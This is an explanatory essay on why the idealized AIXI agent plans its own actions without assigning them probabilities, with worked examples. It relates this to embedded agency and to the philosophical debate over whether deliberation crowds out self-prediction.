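# Deliberation and self-prediction in AIXI: why an agent that computes its own actions does not predict them, and what reflective oracles change

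## AIXI and the claim that it plans its actions instead of predicting them

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s. Sequential decision theory defines the best action for an agent that already knows how its environment responds to what it does. Solomonoff's theory covers how to predict data from an unknown process. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict the rewards that would follow each possible action, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

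No computer can run AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts by assuming unlimited computing power and points out that this does not make artificial intelligence trivial. A machine could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but driving a car would remain hard because nobody has defined the problem exactly. Hutter proposed AIXI as a candidate for the missing definition, and theorists have measured other agents against it ever since. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. Critics also find it useful, because its assumptions are explicit enough to dispute.

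One of those assumptions concerns the agent's own behavior. AIXI assigns a probability to every percept it might receive but not to its own actions. This asymmetry is easy to misread, so it helps to see exactly where it enters the mathematics.

### Histories, policies and environments

At each step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence exchanged before step $t$, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

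A policy and an environment together generate a history. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action after every history, and the environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each next percept after every history and action. Both probabilities may depend on the whole history. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) makes the simplifying assumption that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Without that assumption, an environment can contain traps with no way out, or other agents that are learning at the same time.

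The agent's aim is to collect reward, and the value of a policy measures how well it does so:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Value is the expected weighted average of future rewards when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$, given what has happened so far. The weights are the discounts $\gamma_k$. They have a finite sum because an endless sum of unweighted rewards could be infinite, which would make it impossible to compare policies by their totals. With geometric discounting, the usual choice, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. A finite lifetime of $m$ steps is the special case in which the weights are zero after step $m$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value.

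An environment on its own does not determine how probable a history is. Multiplying its step-by-step probabilities gives

$$\nu(e_1\mid a_1)\;\times\;\nu(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\;\times\cdots\times\;\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

which is the probability that the environment returns the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ when someone feeds it the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$. The shorthand for this product is $\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})$, where the double bar marks the actions as inputs. For any one sequence of actions, the probabilities of all the possible percept sequences add up to 1. Add them up over all action sequences as well, and with two available actions the total after ten steps is 1,024. Leike warns readers about this in a footnote: the environment "is *not* a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts". To get the probability of a history one has to multiply in the policy's probabilities,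 step by step, from outside.

### Solomonoff's mixture and Hutter's version of it

An agent that does not know its environment needs some way of spreading its belief over candidates. Solomonoff's proposal, for the simpler task of predicting a sequence of symbols, starts from a universal computer, a machine $U$ that can run any program. Feed it a program made of fair coin flips. The probability that its output begins with the string $x$ is

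$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over programs $p$ that print something beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. Every program that fits the data contributes, and short ones contribute far more: a program ten bits shorter counts for 1,024 times as much. To forecast how $x$ will continue, one divides $M(xy)$ by $M(x)$.

The same quantity has a second description, as a mixture: a weighted average of hypotheses, with weights that follow Bayes' rule as data come in. Each hypothesis $\nu$ starts with a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to slightly less than 1. The technical literature speaks of "semimeasures" for this reason.)

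Hutter's contribution was to generalize this prior "to include action conditions". The agent's actions go onto a separate input tape, which the hypothesis reads as it runs, and the hypothesis writes percepts onto its output tape. The mixture becomes

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t}),$$

with $w_\nu$ again shrinking as the complexity of $\nu$ grows. After each step the weights change by a rule that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write as

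$$w(\nu\mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)} .$$

A hypothesis gains weight when it assigned a higher probability to the actual percept than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one. The action appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so a hypothesis's weight does not depend on how well it predicted the action.

An agent that takes its actions as given can learn what they lead to without understanding where they come from. Because $\xi$ contains the true environment $\mu$ with some positive weight $w_\mu$, it always gives a percept sequence at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, whatever the actions were. This property, called dominance, makes learning possible. Leike uses it to prove that the value $\xi$ assigns to a policy converges to the true value as the agent follows that policy.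 The theorem covers *every* policy, including ones that no program could compute. However, Leike notes that the agent learns the value of what it does, and not necessarily of the alternatives it never tries.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every lower semicomputable environment, so it is slightly wider than the class of computable environments that informal accounts describe. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if some program can print an increasing series of lower bounds that converges to it, without indicating how close the bounds are. It is *limit-computable* if some program's guesses converge to it, where the guesses may move up as well as down, again without indicating how close they are. Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The mixture $\xi$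 over AIXI's hypothesis class is also lower semicomputable.

### The planning formula

Given $\xi$, AIXI's choice at step $t$ for a lifetime of $m$ steps is

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m}).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the mixture's probability for a complete sequence of percepts, given a complete sequence of actions. The past part of both sequences is fixed at what actually happened. The bracket is the discounted reward that the future part would bring. The sums average over possible percepts, and each maximum selects the best action at its point in the future. The outermost operation returns the action with the highest total, and AIXI takes it. For an endless lifetime, $m$ grows without bound.

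Because the maxima and sums alternate, each later maximum sits inside the earlier sums, so the plan can specify a different action for each percept that might come before it. The formula therefore describes a tree in which choices alternate with chance events. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's interactive introduction to AIXI, calls the expression "expectimax" and presents it as a generalization of minimax, the method chess programs use to look ahead. The tree grows so fast that two actions and two percepts give more than a million possible futures after ten steps.

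Evaluating a fixed policy also involves working through the tree, but at each action level the calculation averages over the actions, weighting each by the probability $\pi(a\mid h)$ that the policy gives it. AIXI's formula takes the maximum at those levels instead. Maximizing does not require a probability for each action, as averaging does, so the formula uses no forecast of the agent's own actions, present or future.

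Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, print the formula in an equivalent form, with the mixture written out as a sum over programs $q$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The machine takes the program $q$ and the actions as inputs, and it outputs only observations and rewards.

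### Two buttons

A toy case makes the point concrete. Take an agent with only two hypotheses. In environment $L$ the button marked "left" always pays 1 and "right" always pays 0; in environment $R$ it is the other way round. The agent gives $L$ a weight of 0.75 and $R$ a weight of 0.25. With one step left to live and no discounting, the action values are

- left: $0.75\times1+0.25\times0=0.75$
- right: $0.75\times0+0.25\times1=0.25$

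and the agent presses left. With two steps left, either button reveals which environment is the real one, because the reward settles the matter. Whatever the reward turns out to be, the inner maximum then picks the paying button and adds 1. The values become 1.75 for left and 1.25 for right. Note what the agent takes for granted in that extra 1: at the second step it will press the better button. An agent that gave itself an even chance of pressing either one would count on only 0.5 there, and would value left at 1.25. AIXI has no such doubt about itself, and its formula has no term in which to express one.

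Adding noise to the rewards makes the weights easier to follow. In each environment, the rewarded button now gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other button does so with probability 0.2. With a single step to go, pressing left has an expected reward of $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.65$ and pressing right has an expected reward of 0.35, so the agent again presses left. The weights then change as follows.

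| Moment | Weight of $L$ | Weight of $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After pressing left, before the reward arrives | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After left and a reward of 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| After left and a reward of 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Pressing the left button does not change the agent's weights on $L$ and $R$. Only the reward changes them, and a reward of 0 reverses which environment the agent considers more likely. The hypotheses contain no forecasts of the agent's own actions, so the agent learns nothing about its environment from the fact that it pressed left. If they had contained such forecasts, and $L$ had given "left" a higher probability than $R$ did, the press would also have changed the weights.

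### Wyeth's remark

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (July 2025), Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo who has worked on AIXI with Hutter, discusses a machine that overheats and so carries out actions other than the ones it computed. Wyeth writes that AIXI would not learn to expect this because "it does not predict its own decisions, it plans them". Wyeth adds in a footnote, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." The phrase comes from a debate in philosophy over whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding.

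AIXI's formula fills every maximum in the tree with an action, so in choosing one action AIXI also computes what it would do after every possible continuation. In the setting for which Hutter designed AIXI, this plan is reliable. Leike notes that an agent of this kind, on reaching a later history, does what it had already planned to do there, provided its discounting is consistent over time. The plan is still not a prediction, because AIXI does not assign the planned action a probability, and it does not lower its confidence in anything if a different action is executed, as a predictor would. This difference can be observed only when the executed action differs from the computed one.

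The footnote can also be read as explaining why AIXI fails to do this, but it combines several largely unrelated explanations as if they were one.

One explanation, already given by the formulas above, is that actions are inputs. A hypothesis in AIXI's class is a rule for producing percepts from actions, so it assigns no probability to the actions themselves. This is true however intelligent or large the agent is. Even the simple two-button agent assigns no probability to its pressing left. The same holds for any agent that plans with a mixture over environments, which Meulemans and colleagues call "decoupled". Because this feature results from how hypotheses are defined, a different definition can remove it. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes", hypotheses that generate the agent's actions along with its percepts.

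That repair runs into a different obstacle, computability. Wyeth recalls once believing that the solution was simply to apply Solomonoff's original mixture to the whole history, actions included. The mixture can be applied this way, but it is only sure to learn sequences that come from some process in its hypothesis class, and AIXI's actions do not. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI has a "harder incomputability level" than the environments it considers. The mixture $\xi$ is lower semicomputable, but the policy that maximizes over it is not. Wyeth's informal version is that "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it". So even if the hypotheses did assign probabilities to actions, none of them would describe AIXI's own policy. A device called a reflective oracle can remove this obstacle too, by bringing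 the agent and its hypotheses to the same level of computability.

A shortage of time cannot explain why AIXI does not predict its own actions, although the words "crowds out" suggest that deliberation and self-prediction compete for time. An agent with a deadline might have to give up one to do the other, and if it can predict its choice only by running through the deliberation, the prediction arrives no sooner than the choice. This is a serious consideration for a person or a physical computer. Hutter's definition of AIXI, however, assumes unlimited computation, so predicting itself would leave AIXI no less time for planning. Wyeth says in the same post that AIXI "just isn't computationally bounded" and so would have no use for calculators or scratchpads. Time can run short for AIXI's bounded relatives, such as AIXI*tl*, which Hutter constructed to outperform every agent limited to computation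 time $t$ and program length $l$, and which needs computation time of the order of $t\cdot2^l$.

The footnote is therefore literally true of AIXI only if "crowds out" is not meant in its economic sense. Wyeth attached it to a passage about an agent that never compares its intended actions with its actual ones, and that passage best fits the explanation from inputs. Computability explains why the most obvious way to get the agent to make this comparison is not guaranteed to work.

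### Dualistic and embedded agents

All of this rests on an idea of what an agent is, which Demski and Garrabrant, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her choice of action is a fact about that world, and her mind is made of the same parts as everything else in it.

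AIXI is a *dualistic* agent, like Alexei. It stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts, whereas an *embedded* agent like Emmy is part of the world it reasons about. AIXI's hypotheses describe the environment as a separate machine connected to the agent by a pair of tapes. Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI is outside its own class of environments and so cannot consider itself embedded in one of them. Leike thinks the dualistic assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, because the hardware they run on is part of the environment.

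Demski and Garrabrant list several ways in which an embedded agent differs from AIXI, and the explanations of Wyeth's footnote correspond to them fairly closely. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, so its actions cannot simply be inputs to the world. It is made of the same kind of material as its environment, whereas AIXI is uncomputable and its environments are computable. It is also smaller than its environment, so it will run short of memory and time. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these differences are interconnected and do not divide the subject into separate parts.

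Wyeth is more willing to treat embeddedness and limited computation as separate problems. On this view, an environment that tampers with an agent's code poses a side-channel problem, which would remain even if the agent had unlimited computing power. Wyeth therefore asks how a computationally unbounded embedded agent should act, but concedes that the question may not make sense. Any agent inside a universe with limited computation also has limited computation, so a theory of the unbounded case might turn out to be a "theory of nothing".

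## The philosophical debate over predicting one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the phrase that Wyeth borrowed, using it for a claim about rational people that Wolfgang Spohn had already defended in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). Spohn held that a decision theory should not assign probabilities to the acts an agent is choosing among, and he criticized Richard Jeffrey's theory, among others, for doing so. He expected almost everyone to agree, but the claim is still disputed.

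Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues against the thesis that while you are deliberating about what to do, you cannot rationally have credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) about what you will do. Suppose you are deciding whether to have red or white wine with dinner. According to the thesis, you may not assign any probability to choosing red, although the waiter may, and you could have done so this morning and can again once you have decided. Hájek calls the probabilities that the thesis rules out *option-credences*. He also points out that the word "prediction" is too narrow, because someone who thinks red and white equally likely has not predicted either, and the thesis also rules out that state of mind.

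### What the thesis claims and how far it reaches

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It has many supporters, since it is odd to keep deliberating when you are already certain what you will do. The strong thesis is that the agent gives its options no probabilities at all. Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis, and the rest of the debate is about it.

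Two milder claims are easily confused with the strong thesis. The first is that option-credences contribute nothing to a decision, but that having them is not irrational. Levi comes close to this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), his reply to Rabinowicz, where he says that an agent could assign such credences without contradicting itself, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon". The second is that option-credences are unstable because they shift as the agent thinks. Instability alone does not establish the strong thesis, since a credence that keeps changing still has a value at each moment.

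The thesis also covers only the choice at hand. Levi lets an agent predict its own later choices just as it would predict somebody else's. Spohn seems to have once considered extending the ban to future acts, but by 1999 he had confined it to present ones. Ledwig argues in *The no probabilities for acts-principle* (2005) that this narrower reading is better. Askell asks a further question in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), which is whether anyone could accurately predict a person who sets out to defy the prediction. That question concerns what is possible, whereas Spohn and Levi are concerned with what is rational.

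Even with this restriction, the ban spreads. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, which would worry his wife. Say that you give her worrying a probability of 0.9 if you go to Iraq and 0.1 if you go to Italy. If you also have an overall credence that she will worry, the probability calculus fixes your credence in going to Iraq:

$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \neg A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid\neg A)},$$

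where $A$ is going to Iraq and $E$ is her worrying. An overall credence of 0.3 that she will worry gives $(0.3-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)=0.25$ for Iraq. The thesis therefore has to rule out a credence about her worrying too, and about anything else that you think depends on your choice. Spohn and Levi accept this. They lose little by it as far as deciding is concerned, because the conditional probabilities (how likely she is to worry *if* you go) survive, and those are what you need to compare the two holidays.

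### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn's and Levi's best-known argument starts from an old way of measuring belief. Suppose you would pay up to 90 for a bet that returns 200 if it rains tomorrow, and would sell the same bet to someone else for 90 or more. Your betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, and it is natural to call this your credence in rain. The argument runs:

1. To have a credence in something is to have a betting rate for it.
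2. A betting rate requires a single price at which you would either buy or sell the bet, and this price must stay in proportion to the prize.
3. No such price exists for a bet on an act you are now choosing.
4. So you have no credence about that act.

A small example supports the third premise. Tea is worth 10 to you and coffee is worth 9, so if nobody interferes you will drink tea. Now someone offers a bet that pays 5 if you drink coffee. If you buy it at price $C$ and drink coffee, you end up with $9+5-C$, and if you refuse it and drink tea you have 10. It is worth buying at any price below 4, and then switching to coffee. That suggests a betting rate of 4/5 for an act you had no intention of performing a moment ago. The rate also changes with the size of the prize:

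| Prize if you drink coffee | Price at which buying stops being worthwhile | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 |

You would sell the coffee bet for any positive sum, however small, because you could then drink tea and keep the money. So your buying price for the 5-unit bet is 4, and your selling price is almost zero. Unlike a bet on rain, which doesn't affect the weather, a bet on coffee gives you a monetary reason to drink coffee. Your response to it therefore reveals how much you like coffee, not how likely you thought you were to drink it.

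Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same result in the theory of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined credence through an agent's choices among gambles. Adding a gamble on whether the agent will accept another gamble only raises or lowers what the agent gets for accepting. The thesis is therefore true almost by definition in Ramsey's theory. Ramsey seems to have seen this. He wrote that one's own present act is not "an intellectual problem", because one is deciding whether to do it, not trying to discover whether one will.

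Critics of the argument dispute its first premise. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. This shows that the bet is a bad way to measure his belief, not that he had no belief before anyone offered it. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote, likewise says that option-credences are difficult to measure but not incoherent.

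Rabinowicz also finds a problem within the argument itself. Paying 3.90 for the coffee bet makes sense only if you are sure that you will go on to drink the coffee. That requires being sure that you will do whatever is best for you, and the weak thesis rules out this kind of certainty about your own choice. The argument can be repaired by assuming only that you would *probably* follow through. The conclusion is then that the offer of a bet changes how likely you are to drink coffee, so no fixed betting rate can represent your credence. But the same is true of a bet on what you will drink next Tuesday, and Levi thinks you can have credences about that. Rabinowicz suggests imagining that you forget the bet as soon as you have placed it. This removes the incentive from Tuesday's choice, but not from a choice you are making at the same moment as the bet, because you have no time to forget.

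Rabinowicz grants that betting rates for present options do not exist, but he denies that this rules out credences about them, and he describes an arrangement that could in principle detect those credences. You promise either to buy or to sell a bet at a stated price, and the other party decides which only afterwards. Because you have no idea whether you will be buying or selling, the promise gives you no reason to choose one drink over the other. Suppose your credence that you will choose coffee is 0.2 and the bet pays 5 if you do. At a price of 1, buying and selling each have an expected value of zero. At a price of 2, selling is worth +1 and buying −1; at 0.50, buying is worth +0.50 and selling −0.50. If you judge a promise by the worse of its two sides, you will accept only a price of 1, and dividing that by the prize of 5 gives your credence. Rabinowicz admits that this method could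 hardly ever be used in practice, since people usually have some idea of what the other party wants. It also depends on a cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty that Levi does not share.

### Levi's vacuity argument

Levi's other main argument is that an agent with option-credences would have nothing left to choose. An option is *admissible* if the principles of rational choice permit it. If tea has a utility of 10 and coffee has a utility of 9, only tea is admissible.

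1. The principles of rational choice sometimes exclude an option that is open to the agent.
2. An agent that has credences about its options must be certain of choosing an admissible one.
3. If an agent is certain that it will not do something, then that is not one of its options.
4. So every option open to such an agent is admissible, and the principles never exclude anything, which contradicts 1.

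The argument for the second premise also uses bets. Suppose a bet pays 5 if you drink tea. You can buy it at any price up to 5, drink tea, and be no worse off. Your betting rate for tea is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, you are certain that you will drink tea. By the third premise, coffee is then no longer an option, so the advice to choose the better drink applies to only one drink.

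Hájek disputes almost every step of this argument. Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, since they have plenty of evidence of their own lapses. Being sure that you will not take an option also does not remove it. In Hájek's example, a restaurant offers a shot of petrol after dinner, and you could still order it even if you are certain that you won't. Levi evidently uses "option" to mean something the agent has not yet ruled out, but then it is less obvious that principles of choice become pointless when they only confirm what the agent has already ruled out.

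Hájek's most damaging objection grants that the agent is certain it will choose an admissible option. The agent may still need an hour to work out which option that is, and during that hour all its options remain available. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer immediately. But such an agent does not deliberate, so, as Hájek says, rationality would crowd out deliberation.

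Rabinowicz objects to the tea bet by comparing the bettor to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver would gladly swerve and accelerate together, but will not accelerate alone if there is any doubt about the swerving. Similarly, you may be willing to buy the tea bet for 5 and drink tea without being willing to buy the bet for 5 on its own. Only willingness to buy the bet on its own would show that your betting rate is 1.

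Levi answers that his case has no room for such doubt. Once somebody offers the bet, "buy it and drink tea" is one of your options, and regarding something as an option means being sure that it will happen if you choose it. If you consider the bet separately and treat what you will drink as something still to find out, you have stopped deliberating about the drink, and Levi accepts that you can then have credences about it.

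This does meet the objection about the driver, but it also shows how much Levi's conclusion depends on his explicit assumption that credences are the numbers that set betting rates and expected values. Someone who drops that assumption can keep option-credences without contradiction. The remaining disagreement between Levi and his critics is about what credences are for. Levi thinks a degree of belief that cannot guide a choice has no function. Hájek thinks credences are primarily for recording uncertainty, and someone in the middle of a decision is plainly uncertain about how it will turn out.

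Spohn had argued more directly that probabilities for your own acts have no use in a decision. You consider what would follow from each act and how much you would like it, then choose the act you like best, however probable it was. Rabinowicz replies that uselessness is a poor reason to delete a belief. This morning's credence that you would choose red wine rested on evidence, and opening the wine list does not refute that evidence. He adds that such credences can save effort, because an unattractive option that you are very unlikely to take deserves less thought. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. Standard decision theory makes no use of how much you would like events beyond your control to happen, but nobody infers that you have no preferences about them.

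### The agent's point of view

Hájek says that many philosophers, when pressed for their reasons, give a vaguer argument about agency and free will. He finds a more exact version in Jennie Louise, who sets it out without quite endorsing it. In this version, you deliberate on the assumption that you are an agent who can act on reasons, but when you predict what you will do, you regard yourself as an object moved by causes you do not control. You cannot consistently see yourself in both ways at once, so you cannot deliberate and predict at the same time.

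The weak point is the account of prediction. If predicting a person's act meant denying their agency, your friends would deny yours whenever they guessed what you would order. They may guess well because they understand your reasons. You can predict your own choice for next Tuesday in the same way, knowing that you will be free when the day comes. Huw Price once offered a variant in which the deliberating agent has no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek replies that you have all the evidence an onlooker has, such as your past choices, and that you can also feel yourself leaning toward the red.

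*Episteme* published Vavova's reply, *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), alongside Hájek's paper. Vavova concedes that Hájek has refuted most of the arguments for the thesis, but she thinks that the choice of wine is too easy to show why anyone believed it. In her main example, which comes from Berislav Marušić, you are considering whether to train for a marathon and have kept about 30 percent of your past exercise resolutions. Believing that you will follow through goes against the evidence, but if you believe that you probably will not, it is hard to see how you can sincerely resolve to run.

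Vavova then changes the case so that you are perfectly reliable in your training, but a draw for places in the race gives you only a 30 percent chance of getting in. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on you in both cases, but you would be making a mistake if you treated them alike, since you can decide to keep training but can't decide to win a draw. Her thesis is that deliberation complicates prediction, not that you should have no credence. The statistics still have to enter into deliberation somehow, because a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit will plan badly. She sketches two ways this might work. Perhaps you may be more confident of success than the statistics would suggest, though this breaks the rule that credences should match known chances. Or perhaps you should treat the 30 percent as a less reliable estimate when the outcome is up to you.

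The marathon example differs somewhat from the case Spohn and Levi had in mind, because whether you are still training in three months depends on dozens of later choices, and Levi allows credences about those. The example shows that an agent may need to use evidence about its own future conduct differently from an observer, but it gives no reason to think that a credence about the choice you are making now is irrational.

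Joyce (2007) has another explanation of what is special about the agent's position. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, he holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts. As Liu and Price report the argument, this freedom differs from wishful thinking because a belief such as "I am deciding on tea" tends to make itself true. Whichever drink you choose, your belief will have evidence in its favor by the time you hold it, so you may set aside your long record of choosing coffee. On this account, your confidence in "I decide on tea" rises as tea comes to look better than coffee, and you have decided when it reaches certainty. Joyce agrees with Levi that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". He keeps credences about one's own acts out of the calculation of an act's value, but he thinks nobody can explain how deliberation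 produces action without them.

### Liu and Price's proposed core

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of this dispute is about words. DARC is Hájek's acronym for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". A follower of Ramsey would see what Joyce describes as growing confidence in "I decide on tea" as a half-formed intention. The confidence and the intention both have a strength and a content, and the two sides differ on whether to call such a state a belief.

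Liu and Price think the debate has a true idea underneath it, which philosophers call *transparency*. You normally answer a question about what you believe now by considering the world. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind, as you would have to if they asked what you believed yesterday. Richard Moran, on whose work Liu and Price draw, distinguishes two ways of knowing your own mind. You can gather evidence about yourself as though you were somebody else, or you can know what you think by making up your mind. A question about what you believe now normally calls for the second.

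Liu and Price apply this to action. The owner of a guesthouse asks you each morning whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. You can answer the question about tomorrow by considering your habits. One day, annoyed by your bad forecasts, she asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it *today*. The second question has no separate answer while you are still deciding, because to answer it you would have to decide about the toast, which she had already asked you to do. On this view, deliberation excludes a credence about your present act that you reach by treating yourself as evidence, but not one that you reach by deliberating, even tentatively.

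One of Hájek's main complaints is that, under the thesis, your credences vanish when you begin to deliberate and reappear when you stop, though you get no new evidence either time. Liu and Price reply with the example of Miss Marple, who is 75 percent confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important, and she spends the afternoon thinking it through. During that time, it would be misleading to report her credence as 75 percent, and she does not yet have a new one. Any real thinker who takes time to absorb evidence will have such gaps. Liu and Price also accept saying that Marple still has her old credence, marked as under review, as long as everyone understands that it no longer guides her.

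Liu and Price's version is easier to defend than Spohn and Levi's, largely because it rules out only one source of option-credences. It also relies on the idea that an agent is whoever takes responsibility for the decision. Liu and Price imagine a phone that forecasts its owner's choices while the owner is still making them. If the owner and the phone are counted as a single agent, that agent has option-credences and the thesis is false of it. Liu and Price accept this, but say that the phone is not part of the agent in their sense because it takes no responsibility for what the owner decides.

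### Skyrms's model of deliberation

In 1990 Brian Skyrms published a sensible theory of deliberation built on option-credences, which counts against the claim that they have no place in deliberation. The agent starts undecided, with some credence in each of its options. It uses those credences to calculate each option's expected value, then raises its credence in the options that do better than its present mixture of inclinations and lowers its credence in the others. It repeats this until the credences stop changing. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) writes the rule for two options so that the probability of an act changes at a rate proportional to its expected value minus the other's.

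In the case of tea and coffee, tea is worth more at every stage, so its probability climbs to 1. Deliberation can go differently when an agent's credence about its own act is evidence about the world. In a well-known story, Death has predicted whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for you there. Suppose that escaping is worth 1 and meeting Death is worth 0, and that you trust the prediction so fully that your credence in finding Death in a city always equals your credence in going there. You begin with a credence of 0.7 that you will go to Damascus, so going there is worth 0.3 and going to Aleppo is worth 0.7. If each round of thought moves your credence toward the better option by a quarter of the difference in value, your credence in going to Damascus falls to 0.6, then to 0.55 and 0.525, and approaches 0.5, where the two cities have equal value. Frank Arntzenius, who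 built on Skyrms's work, accepts this as a legitimate end to deliberation, even though you are still not certain what you will do.

An agent's state at the start of deliberation can also affect which act it settles on. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose an agent values an act by what the act would indicate about the world, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which taking only the closed box raises the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking only the closed box has the higher value when $\Delta\times1{,}000{,}000$ exceeds 1,000, which means when $\Delta$ is above 0.001.

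Skyrms assumes that $\Delta$ shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes surer of its choice, because the agent can by then learn from its own state of mind most of what it would have learned from the act. In Huttegger's analysis, an agent that starts out evenly divided moves toward taking one box until $\Delta$ has fallen to 0.001, and stays there with some probability of taking both. An agent that starts out almost certain of taking both boxes has a tiny $\Delta$ from the start and becomes certain of taking both. The two agents have the same values and face the same problem, and differ only in their initial option-credences.

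Spohn replied to examples of this sort in private correspondence with Rabinowicz. He argued that decision theory evaluates acts, and that a theory of how people think their way to a choice is something different. This is a fair defense of his claim about decision models, but the claim that option-credences are irrational still fails, because Skyrms's agent has them throughout its deliberation, uses them, and never contradicts itself. The agent also avoids the fallacy that worried Joyce, of reasoning that it should go to Damascus because it probably will. Instead, it reasons that since it is inclined to go to Damascus, Death is probably there, which is a reason to go elsewhere.

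### How AIXI compares

AIXI formally meets Spohn's requirement because its formula contains no probabilities for acts. But the thesis is about what a rational agent may believe, and it makes sense only for an agent that could have such a belief. In the morning, Levi's diner has a credence about which wine to expect with dinner, gives it up when the waiter arrives, and has one again after ordering. AIXI cannot have a credence about its own choice at any time.

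The difference is clearest with later choices, which Spohn and Levi allow an agent to predict. Rabinowicz describes a game in which the first player can stop, giving both players 9, or pass the move to a second player. The second player can stop, giving both 0, or pass it back. The first player then picks between 10 for each and 0 for each. If the second player is sure to pass it back, the first player should pass only if the probability of picking the 10 at the end is more than 0.9. Someone who knows that they get careless late in a game might reasonably take the 9. AIXI cannot take the risk of its own later mistake into account, so it counts the 10 in full and passes.

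Hájek's complaint that missing probabilities for actions spread to the outcomes of those actions also applies to AIXI. The two-button agent has a probability of reward given each button it might press, but no overall probability of reward, just as Spohn and Levi allow you no probability that your wife will worry. This does not harm planning, which needs only the conditional probabilities.

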